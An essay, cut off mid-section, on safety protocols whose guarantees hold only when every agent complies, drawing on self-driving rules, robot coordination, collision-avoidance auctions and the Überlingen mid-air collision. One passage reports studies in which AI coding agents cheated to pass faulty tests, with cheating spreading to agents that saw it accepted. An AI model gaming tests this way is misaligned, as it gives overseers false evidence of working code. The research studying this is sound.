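# Safety guarantees that only hold when every agent adopts the same protocol

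## What it means for a guarantee to depend on everyone

Many methods for keeping a group of independent agents safe consist of a protocol and an argument that nothing goes wrong if every agent follows it. The agents may be cars, computers, AI systems, companies or states, and the protocol is a shared set of rules that fixes what each one does in each situation. Engineers can often prove that a protocol works when everyone adopts it, but much less follows from such a proof if some agents never adopt the protocol, or adopt it and then cheat.

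Two cars on a single-lane road are the smallest case of a guarantee that depends on everyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) analyzes this case as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule set developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The paper defines a following distance that is enough for the rear car as long as the front car never brakes harder than an agreed limit. To avoid being hit from behind, the front car in turn depends on the rear car to react within a set time and then brake at least as hard as a second agreed value. If both keep to their limits and neither reverses, they cannot collide. Extending this reasoning to all road users gives a world without accidents, which the paper calls "utopia".

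Write $C_i$ for "agent $i$ follows protocol P" and $S$ for "the outcome is safe". The result then has the form

$$(C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n) \rightarrow S.$$

An implication with a false premise is compatible with any outcome. If the front car brakes harder than the limit, the proof no longer applies and, in the words of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, "there might be an accident", but there might also be none. One deviation removes the reason for believing $S$ without showing that $S$ is false. Whether the cars collide then depends on facts the proof never used, such as how much extra room the rear driver left.

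If a system is safe whenever every agent follows the protocol, then a crash means that at least one agent deviated. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats this as a practical way to assign liability, since the party that broke the rules is at fault. In what Hasuo calls an "assume-guarantee" structure, the safety proof for each car assumes that the others act responsibly, and each car must behave so that the others can assume the same of it. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not comply.

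Even if every agent complies, a proof can miss something that safety depends on. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that safety is not compositional: agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Checking agents one at a time therefore can't establish $S$, and a proof must cover their joint behaviour. A proof about a system's records can also miss what happens outside them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on binding commitments for AI agents, gives the example of a payment recorded within budget, which does not establish that the service charged no additional fees.

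### Universal, threshold and unilateral guarantees

The zero-accident result is a universal guarantee, meaning that it ensures safety only if every agent follows the protocol. A threshold guarantee holds as long as no more than a stated number $f$, or share, of the agents deviate. For example, the classic protocols that let computers reach agreement despite hostile machines require that less than a third of the machines be hostile. A universal guarantee is a threshold guarantee with $f = 0$.

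A unilateral guarantee holds for any agent that follows the protocol, whatever the others do. Its form is $C_i \rightarrow S_i$, where $S_i$ is some good outcome for agent $i$ alone. Its drawback is usually that $S_i$ contains little, although it sounds like the best of the three. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, aim for a car that will never *cause* an accident, not one that will never be *in* an accident. A car with traffic on every side can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position would be "staying in the parking lot".

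Designers can make a unilateral guarantee stronger by assuming worse behaviour from everybody else, but performance quickly suffers. If the rear car makes no assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake, it must treat every car in front as if it were already standing still. Its safety then no longer depends on the other driver's restraint, but traffic can't flow normally.

### Who deviates

A non-compliant agent has not adopted the protocol, or breaks it for its own advantage, without aiming to harm anyone. A driver who tailgates to get home sooner is non-compliant. An adversarial agent breaks the protocol to make the scheme fail, like a fraudster who brakes hard so the car behind hits him and he can claim the insurance.

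A less obvious member of the group is the naive agent, which acts in good faith but makes no allowance for others who exploit or ignore the rules. An example is a driver who enters a junction on green without checking whether someone is running the red. This driver breaks the Mobileye rules, which include "Right-of-way is given, not taken" and a duty to avoid any crash that one can avoid without causing another. Under a protocol without such clauses, the same driver would be fully compliant and could still be hit.

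A guarantee can hold against one kind of deviating agent and fail against another. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) counts a protocol as safe if no alliance of agents can wrong an outsider without also wronging one of its own members. In its example, three people take turns as the trusted go-between for exchanges between the other two, and anyone who cheats loses all future exchanges. That deters a selfish cheat who wants to keep trading, but not a saboteur who accepts that loss or someone who cheats once and leaves. Computer scientists often avoid guessing at motives by proving their results against a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way at all. Protocols proven safe this way tend to need more resources to run.

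### The arithmetic of full compliance

Suppose each of $n$ agents deviates independently with probability $q$. The probability that all of them comply is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1%, that is about 90% for 10 agents, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. For a guarantee that depends on all 1,000 agents to hold 90% of the time, each agent must deviate less than about once in 9,500 times.

If $q$ is the chance that an agent deviates on a given task, then $n$ has to count tasks rather than agents. Ten agents that each do a hundred tasks are as likely to produce at least one deviation as a thousand agents that each do one task.

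Published safety tests give a rough idea of the size of $q$ for current AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In reports from November 2026, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Cheating on a task differs from breaking a safety protocol, so I would not rely on the exact values. But at the lowest of these rates, a hundred agents would all comply 45% of the time, and at the highest, about one time in a billion.

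Tolerating some deviations changes the sum. The guarantee now holds whenever the number of deviating agents is anywhere from 0 to $f$, so the probabilities of all those cases add up:

$$\Pr(\text{at most } f \text{ deviate}) = \sum_{k=0}^{f} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

With $q$ still at 1%, the chance that the guarantee holds is as follows.

| Deviations tolerated ($f$) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
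|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.95% | 7% |
| 20 | 100% | over 99.99% | 99.85% |

Tolerating a small fixed number of deviating agents helps a small group considerably but does almost nothing for a large one. If the number tolerated grows in proportion to the group, larger groups are safer when the tolerated share is above $q$, the expected rate of deviation, and less safe when it is below. Suppose $q$ is 1%. A protocol that tolerates 2% of agents deviating keeps its guarantee 92% of the time with 100 agents and 99.85% with 1,000. If it tolerates only 0.5%, the figure falls from 40% with 200 agents to 7% with 1,000.

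### When agents deviate together

All of this assumes that agents err independently, which is a poor assumption for copies of one AI model. The copies share their weights and often their instructions, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the others.

In the extreme case, 100 copies always act alike, all complying 99% of the time and all deviating 1% of the time. Compared with agents that deviate independently, this raises the chance that a universal guarantee holds from 37% to 99%. But if the guarantee tolerates five deviations, the chance of failure rises from about 0.05% to 1%, and a failure involves 100 deviating agents instead of six or seven.

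Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version of this for agents that act on beliefs about their teammates. In their example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails when either belief is wrong, making the errors fully shared rather than independent cuts the failure rate from 36% to 20%. If the task fails only when both are wrong, the same change raises the rate from 4% to 20%. Correlated errors therefore reduce failures in schemes that need every agent to be right, but increase them in schemes that rely on agents to cover for one another.

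Copies of the same model can make highly correlated errors. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on conventions to interpret each other's hints, and work out which convention each player was using. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11% of the players it had evidence about. Three independent readers with that error rate would all misread the same player about 0.15% of the time. Three copies of Opus did so 9% of the time, so together they were equivalent to 1.11 independent readers.

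A different task gives nearly the same number. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million rough numerical estimates from 15 openly available models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. By the standard formula for the effective size of a correlated sample, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, thirty copies of a model count as 1.1 independent answers. On any single question, the copies' answers scattered independently around a shared wrong value. Three rounds of debate between the copies shrank the scatter by 93% without moving that value.

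Mixing models helps somewhat, but thirty answers from different models would still count as only 1.65 by the same formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are correlated across models generally, and more strongly when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

These are errors of judgement, though, and breaking a rule might work differently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this by giving coding agents problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. A single shared sentence changed every agent's $q$. When agents read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, against 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents also cheated more after seeing others cheat. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheating rose from 44% to 96% once the team's shared record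 contained one accepted cheat.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

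When other agents copy a cheater, a universal guarantee doesn't fail any more often, because the first deviation has already broken it. Imitation does harm threshold guarantees. A scheme that tolerated twenty cheaters among 256 agents would have held against the one that Vaid planted, but the imitators would have pushed the number past twenty.

### Four ways to lose safety

The compliance share is the fraction of agents that follow the protocol. A universal guarantee covers only full compliance, so it can't be used to predict which of several ways safety might change as the share falls below 100%.

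In a sudden collapse, one deviation is enough to end the guarantee. If a hundred people have sworn to keep a secret and one of them talks, the secret is out even if the other ninety-nine stay silent. In a collapse past a threshold, the first deviations do little or no harm because the remaining agents make up for them, but the guarantee fails once too few agents are left to do so. Gradual loss is the mildest pattern, since each deviation removes some of the benefit and leaves the rest in place.

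The last possibility is an outcome worse than having no protocol. Agents who trust a protocol drop precautions that they would otherwise take, so they are more exposed to a deviation than agents who never trusted it. A formula that Beaumaster and Schrater use for beliefs about teammates carries over, at least as a rough model. Set the value of having no protocol at 0 and that of full compliance at 1, let $c$ be the compliance share, and let $\ell$ be the value of relying on an agent that deviates. If the contributions simply add up, the total is

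$$B(c) = c + (1-c)\,\ell.$$

When $\ell$ is 0, relying on a deviating agent brings no benefit but does no harm, so the loss is gradual and half compliance leaves half the benefit. When $\ell$ is negative, the net benefit $B$ crosses zero at a compliance rate of $c^* = |\ell|/(1+|\ell|)$, and below that rate everyone would have been better off without the protocol. If misplaced trust does as much harm as well-placed trust does good, the break-even point is 50% compliance. If it does three times as much harm, the break-even point is 75%.

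In Hanabi, teams that ignored the conventions and gave only hints that were safe under any of them scored 11 to 13 points out of 25, while teams that knew everyone's convention scored 18 to 20. Other teams acted on partly wrong beliefs about the conventions. In a version of the game that allows several mistakes that would otherwise end it, these teams scored lower than the cautious teams once fewer than 62% of their beliefs were correct. In the version that ends at the first such mistake, they needed about 85% to match the cautious teams.

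Averages can hide which of these patterns is at work. If many separate groups of 100 agents each collapse at their first deviation, the fraction of groups that stay safe is 90% when $q$ is 0.1%, 37% when it is 1% and 0.6% when it is 5%. This fraction falls smoothly as $q$ rises, which looks like gradual loss even though each group that fails loses its safety all at once.

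## Collision avoidance that relies on the other party

The formula for the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes plain how much the rear driver takes on trust. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow, at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ to react, and during that time it may still be speeding up, at no more than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until it stops. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let $u = v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$ be the highest speed the rear car can reach before it brakes. At worst, the rear car needs the distance $D_r$ to stop and the front car only $D_f$, where

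$$D_r = \frac{u+v_r}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}.$$

As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show, the smallest gap that rules out a collision is $d_{\min} = D_r - D_f$, where $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the distances the rear and front cars need to stop, or zero if the front car needs the longer distance. Three of the four parameters describe the rear car, so its makers can ensure that they hold, but the fourth, $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, is a guess about how hard the front car might brake.

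For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car then needs up to 139.4 m to stop and the front car at least 56.3 m, so the safe gap is about 83 m.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops within 45 m, and the gap is about 11 m too short. A rear car that accelerated as hard as the rules allow for half a second, then braked as gently as they allow, would hit the front car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). If it held its speed for that half-second instead of accelerating, it would stop with 0.7 m to spare.

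### What the proof needs from the other driver

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than $d_{\min}$, and each car must then give a "proper response". The rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time and then brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

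The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction over the moments when the gap is safe. The rear car starts out with a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to $d_{\min}$, and at that instant the rear car begins its proper response. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, the cars cannot touch before the gap is safe again or the rear car stops. If the rear car stops, it waits until the gap is safe. In both cases the gap becomes safe again, and the same argument applies from that moment.

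This proof uses the front driver's braking limit only once, in the phrase "by the definition of $d_{\min}$", and every later step depends on it.

On a wider road, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and a similar argument covers the two distances together. But the rules now require more of the other driver. When one car follows another, the front car only has to not brake too hard. When two cars drift towards each other from neighbouring lanes, each has to stop its own drift, and when two cars meet head-on in one lane, both have to brake. Suppose they are 60 m apart, each travelling at 10 m/s. If both brake at 2 m/s², each stops in 25 m and they end up 10 m apart. If one never brakes, it will hit the other no matter how hard the other brakes.

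These proofs support the universal guarantee that no cars collide if all comply. The unilateral guarantee, that a car which complies alone will never *cause* a collision, is close to true by definition, because RSS assigns responsibility to whichever party failed to respond properly. Its value depends on whether the rules match what people and courts regard as reasonable care. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out in front of a car that has a green light and is already too close to stop. Under RSS the car is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian, so the guarantee holds even though someone is hurt. For the same reason, RSS allows the car to drive past people at the kerb at normal speed.

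RSS requires drivers to make up for other people's mistakes where they safely can. To plan an evasive manoeuvre, the car assumes the offending car will keep its current acceleration. This assumption works well enough for a driver who isn't looking, but less well for one who reacts to the swerve, and an adversarial driver could follow the swerve.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave out some duties of this kind, such as requiring a front car to speed up whenever another car comes up fast behind it. That duty could conflict with the front car's duty to brake for the car ahead. Each car would then have to reason about all the others at once instead of one at a time, and the proof would need a different method.

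### Robots that publish their plans

Robots with radios can tell each other what they will do next, so they don't have to guess as drivers do. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a protocol in which each robot broadcasts a committed trajectory, a path that it will follow indefinitely unless it replaces it with another. The path first heads towards the robot's goal, then ends in a manoeuvre that the robot can keep up forever, such as flying in a small circle. Before committing to a new path, a robot checks it against the paths of all robots within its communication radius $R^{\text{comm}}$. If it finds no safe path, it stays on the old one.

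A robot can only check against plans it has received, so the protocol has to ensure that robots out of range don't matter. It does this by keeping each path within a planning radius $R^{\text{plan}}$ of the place where the robot committed to it. If $\delta$ is the minimum separation, the two radii must satisfy

$$R^{\text{comm}} = 3R^{\text{plan}} + \delta.$$

The factor of three comes from how far the two robots can move. Suppose robot 2 commits to a path now and later comes too close to robot 1, which committed to its path earlier. Robot 2 moves at most $R^{\text{plan}}$ from its current position. Robot 1 stays within $R^{\text{plan}}$ of where it made its plan, so it can end up at most $2R^{\text{plan}}$ from its current position. The robots must therefore be less than $3R^{\text{plan}} + \delta$ apart when robot 2 commits, which puts them in radio contact. Robot 2 has then received robot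 1's path and, under the protocol, chosen one that avoids it, so the conflict can't arise.

The theorem says that the whole group stays safe forever, and it assumes all of the following about every robot:

- It uses the same minimum separation and communication radius as the rest, and a planning radius that satisfies the equation.
- It joins only once it has a valid path, into a space that was empty at the start.
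- It exchanges full paths with its neighbours instantly.
- It never changes its path at the same moment as a neighbour.
- It checks each new path against all its neighbours' paths, including the areas where they will end up circling.
- It follows the path that it has published.

If one robot publishes a path and then leaves it, every robot it can reach loses the safety guarantee, because the others certified their own paths against one it is no longer following. They may notice and plan again, but the protocol doesn't require them to do so at any particular rate. A robot that can't find a new path falls back on its old one, which the deviating robot may have made unsafe. A robot that never publishes anything is even worse, because its neighbours have nothing to check their paths against.

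Some selfish behaviour would not compromise safety. New paths must avoid the paths already committed, so a robot could replan often to reserve space for itself, and the other robots would have to go round it. They would lose time, but every condition of the theorem would still hold.

Vielmetti and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations with up to 128 vehicles, all of which followed it. No two vehicles came closer than the minimum separation. In the most crowded scenario, 3% of the vehicles failed to reach their goals because a group of them blocked one another. In the city-like scenarios, the vehicles could communicate over 16 units of distance but plan only about 5 units ahead, so the guarantee restricts movement somewhat even when every vehicle complies.

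### Splitting the duty to get out of the way

A safety filter is software that changes a robot's intended movement only if it would lead to danger, and then makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while two robots are far enough apart and zero at the minimum separation. One choice for $h$ is the squared distance between the robots minus the squared minimum separation. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and lowers that limit as $h$ nears zero.

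For robots that steer by accelerating, the restriction becomes an inequality on their accelerations $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}_j$. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, give a condition equivalent to

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i - \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{a}_j \ge b,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ points from robot $j$ to robot $i$ and $b$ depends on their positions and speeds. Robot $i$ controls only the first term and robot $j$ only the second, so something has to settle who does how much. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes the split as a set of weights, which fix how far each agent will depart from what it wants to do in order to meet the shared constraint.

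The simplest version of the split is a sum. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, call the total correction that the group needs the safety deficit $S$. If agent $i$ contributes $\Delta_i$, the filter's condition is

$$\sum_i \Delta_i \ge S.$$

Suppose two agents are responsible for 60% and 40% of the correction and the second does nothing. The sum is then $0.6S$, so the condition fails even though the first agent has followed the scheme. As the two get closer, the deficit changes and the first agent recalculates its contribution, but it still supplies only 60% of the new figure. They may still avoid a collision, because the filter triggers action earlier than is strictly necessary, but this is no longer guaranteed.

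The group can instead make one agent in each pair fully responsible for avoiding a collision. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) proves that this keeps all the agents apart as long as none accelerates towards a neighbour harder than the neighbour's estimate allows for. The other agent in the pair, like the front car in RSS, doesn't have to do anything to avoid a collision as long as it stays within the limits assumed for it.

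Safety therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the other robot's motion. Autenrieb and Spiller's basic filter assumes that the other robot is pulling away just as hard if there is a communication link, and holding its course if there isn't. If a robot with sole responsibility for avoiding a collision assumed cooperation, it would plan to supply only half of the required relative acceleration, and the other robot would not be required to supply the rest.

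### Auctioning the duty, and lying about it

Autenrieb and Spiller use an auction to decide which robot in a pair is responsible for avoiding a collision. Each robot bids the square of how far it would have to depart from its intended acceleration to keep the pair safe by itself, or infinity if doing so would exceed its physical limits. The robot with the lower bid takes responsibility. This kept the robots apart in simulations with 3, 8 and 20 robots in a space of 6 by 6 metres, but every robot bid honestly and carried out the responsibilities it was assigned.

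Each robot calculates its own bid, and nobody checks it. A selfish robot could overstate its costs and leave its neighbours to enforce the collision-avoidance constraints. The system would stay safe as long as the neighbours could satisfy the extra constraints, but the more constraints a robot has, the more likely it is that no acceleration satisfies them all. If two robots both falsely bid infinity, neither would gain, because the scheme makes both enforce the constraint between them until one bid becomes feasible.

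A saboteur would instead bid zero. It would win the duty, its neighbour would drop the constraint, and neither would act. Two rules limit the damage, though both seem to have been meant for other purposes. Each robot can hold only a fixed number of duties, and every robot must guard against very close neighbours, whatever the auction's result.

Corbin and colleagues use payments to discourage selfish lies. Their agents bid for "avoidance credit", which works like a right of way: the credits add up to one, and an agent with more credit makes a smaller share of the correction. Each agent pays according to how much worse off its presence makes the others, judged by their bids. Whatever the others do, an agent can't do better than to bid its true value, so it gains nothing by exaggerating how much swerving would inconvenience it.

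However, honest bidding doesn't ensure that agents actually swerve. An agent could bid nothing, pay nothing, accept most of the duty to avoid a collision and then ignore it. The risk of being hit would deter a selfish agent, but not an adversarial one or a cheap drone in the path of an expensive aircraft. An honest agent might also fail, because the scheme doesn't yet guarantee that each agent is physically able to carry out its share.

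The auction can also concentrate the duty on one agent. Corbin and colleagues ran it on four wheeled robots, each of which valued credit more after every encounter. The robot that had been in the most encounters did 35% less corrective turning than under a filter that ignores preferences, and the group's total effort hardly changed. But by its third encounter this robot held 92% of the credit, so the other robot had to make 92% of the correction. If the other robot had done nothing, the robot with the credit would have made only the remaining 8%.

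### The mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided at 34,890 feet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried working units of TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their units coordinate by radio and issue opposite instructions, one crew to climb and the other to descend.

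The two jets were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two screens, did not notice the conflict in time. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident bureau, reconstructs what followed, in universal time:

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
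| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a "climb" advisory. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller did not know about either aircraft's advisory, and when the Boeing's crew reported its descent, he was busy at the other screen with a third aircraft. Throughout the descent, the altitudes that the Tupolev's TCAS unit stored for the two jets never differed by more than 128 feet, the smallest increment it recorded.

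Either protocol would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Even if the Tupolev's crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and flown level, they would have been about 1,100 feet above the Boeing. So the Boeing's crew didn't strictly need the Tupolev's crew to obey TCAS, as long as they didn't do the opposite.

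At Überlingen, a partly followed protocol did worse than none. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the controller's late instruction would probably have prevented the collision.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, each crew followed the procedures its airline had taught it. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that told pilots to follow TCAS at once.

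International rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. Another stated that nothing in its procedures should stop pilots from using their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots not to delay when an advisory contradicted the controller.

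Seventeen months earlier, the same conflict had nearly caused two airliners to collide in Japan. A controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory to climb, while the other jet was descending as its own TCAS advised. The crews could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision at the last moment, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations to ICAO, which stressed that pilots must always comply with TCAS, came out a few weeks after Überlingen.

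### What changed afterwards

The BFU concluded that TCAS "only makes sense if worldwide all crews rely on the system". One set of reforms was meant to get all crews to do so. In October 2002 the bureau recommended that ICAO give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and ICAO now takes that position, according to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots. In 2004 the bureau also asked for uniform rules and training, audits of how consistently crews respond, and an automatic link that shows controllers each advisory. A 2011 European Union regulation, listed in *TCAS II version 7.1*, set common operating procedures for airborne collision avoidance.

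A software change made TCAS less dependent on both crews following its advisories. The designers had assumed that crews would never manoeuvre against an advisory, so the version in use in 2002 could be slow to reverse its advice when a crew did. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, put the rate of late reversals in such encounters at 4.7 per million flight hours in its *SIR Final Report* (2004). According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), operational experience forced a review of the assumptions behind the reversal logic.

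Version 7.1 can recognise when one aircraft moves against its advisory and both end up going the same way, which the Flight Safety Foundation calls a "vertical chase", and then reverse the advice. At Überlingen, that would have meant telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. The software now responds to the other aircraft's actual movement instead of assuming that its crew will follow the advisory. Like the evasive manoeuvre in RSS, this helps most if the other party carries on as before. If the Tupolev's crew had changed its mind and begun to climb at the same moment, the reversal could have recreated the conflict.

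Version 7.1 also helps crews who try to comply but make a mistake. Some pilots had responded to the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by maneuvering in the wrong direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) lists this problem as one of the two reasons for the new version, which replaced the advisory with "level off, level off".

### The price of relying on nobody

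The example of two cars at 30 m/s shows how much less traffic a lane can carry when drivers make more pessimistic assumptions about each other. The most pessimistic is that the car in front could stop instantly. The last column below shows how many five-metre cars would pass along one lane if every car kept exactly the safe gap. It excludes any gain from automated cars smoothing out stop-and-go waves.

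| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 64 m | 1,560 |
| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| No limit | 139 m | 750 |

If drivers assumed nothing about how hard the car in front can brake, they would have to give up almost 40% of the traffic that the 8 m/s² assumption allows. Raising the assumed limit from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces traffic by only about 11%. If ordinary tyres can deliver roughly 10 m/s² at most, the guarantee then depends on a physical limit instead of the other driver's restraint, which seems worth the lost traffic. It still doesn't cover a front car that hits a wall, which stops it faster than any brake.

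Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, so that every driver knows what to assume. They also warn against rules that forbid a car from ever affecting anyone else. If a car could change lanes only when no one behind would have to slow down, it would wait a long time in dense traffic and hold up the cars behind it.

With safety filters, two agents can each guard against an idle partner by making the whole correction $S$. If each agent's effort is measured as the square of its correction, as in Autenrieb and Spiller's bids, an equal split takes a total effort of $2(S/2)^2 = S^2/2$, and full duplication takes $2S^2$, four times as much. In a crowd, duplication also leaves agents with too many constraints to satisfy at once, which is the problem the auctions were meant to solve.

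Such caution has limits, however much of it an agent applies. A robot under R3R could treat a silent robot as an obstacle that might be anywhere the silent robot can reach. But R3R's paths have to be safe forever, and given enough time, a silent robot that keeps moving can reach almost any place that isn't walled off. Duplicated corrections protect an agent if its partner does nothing, but not if its partner attacks. If an equally powerful agent accelerates straight towards another as hard as it can, the other can at most match that acceleration along the same line, so their closing speed stays the same.

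## Road traffic in which only some cars cooperate

The collision-avoidance rules above protect cars or robots one pair at a time. Other traffic schemes aim to benefit the whole road, through smooth flow, spare capacity or short journeys. Most drivers have never adopted these schemes, so researchers have studied what happens when far fewer than 100% of cars comply. A few per cent of cars can calm stop-and-go traffic, but short following distances bring little benefit until most cars keep them.

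### How stop-and-go waves grow

Crowded traffic can stop and start repeatedly even without an accident, a junction or a lane change. One driver slows a little. The driver behind reacts late, gets too close and brakes harder, and the next driver brakes harder still, until somebody further back has to stop. Cars leave the jam at the front while others join at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

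Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, reviews the models that mathematicians use for this. In one family, each driver prefers a speed $V(s)$ that depends on the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and also tends to match that car's speed:

$$\dot v = \beta\,[V(s)-v] + \mu\,(v_{\text{lead}}-v).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly drivers correct towards their preferred speed and $\mu$ how strongly they copy the car ahead. When Piccoli simulated 22 cars on a circular road with a model of this kind, stop-and-go waves appeared and persisted. Working through the equation for small disturbances shows that they grow from car to car if

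$$V'(s) > \frac{\beta}{2} + \mu.$$

Traffic waves grow when a small change in the gap to the car ahead changes drivers' preferred speed a lot, but drivers are slow to adjust. On a nearly empty road, a slightly shorter gap doesn't change anyone's preferred speed, so disturbances die out.

The same reasoning gives a rough minimum share of cars that must behave differently. Suppose each human driver passes on a swing in speed multiplied by $g > 1$, and each controlled car passes it on multiplied by $d < 1$. If a share $c$ of the cars are controlled, the swing shrinks along the line when

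$$g^{\,1-c}\,d^{\,c} < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln(1/d)}.$$

If human drivers enlarge each swing by 5% and controlled cars halve it, one controlled car cancels the effect of about 14 human drivers, and the minimum share of controlled cars is 6.6%. If human drivers enlarge each swing by only 2%, the minimum falls to 2.8%. Below the minimum, controlled cars slow the growth of waves but don't stop it. These values of $g$ and $d$ are illustrative, but they show why a small minority could be enough.

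### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They asked the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the traffic. Stop-and-go waves formed in every run, and the team then changed how one car drove.

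In the first experiment, that car ran a controller called FollowerStopper, which holds a steady speed $U$, close to the average speed of the traffic, rather than matching the car ahead. The gap widens when the car ahead speeds up, and the extra room lets the controlled car brake less when the car ahead slows down. The cars behind then follow a car that hardly changes speed.

FollowerStopper overrides $U$ when the gap gets short. It compares the gap with three thresholds,

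$$\Delta x_k = \Delta x_k^0 + \frac{(\Delta v_-)^2}{2d_k}, \qquad k = 1,2,3,$$

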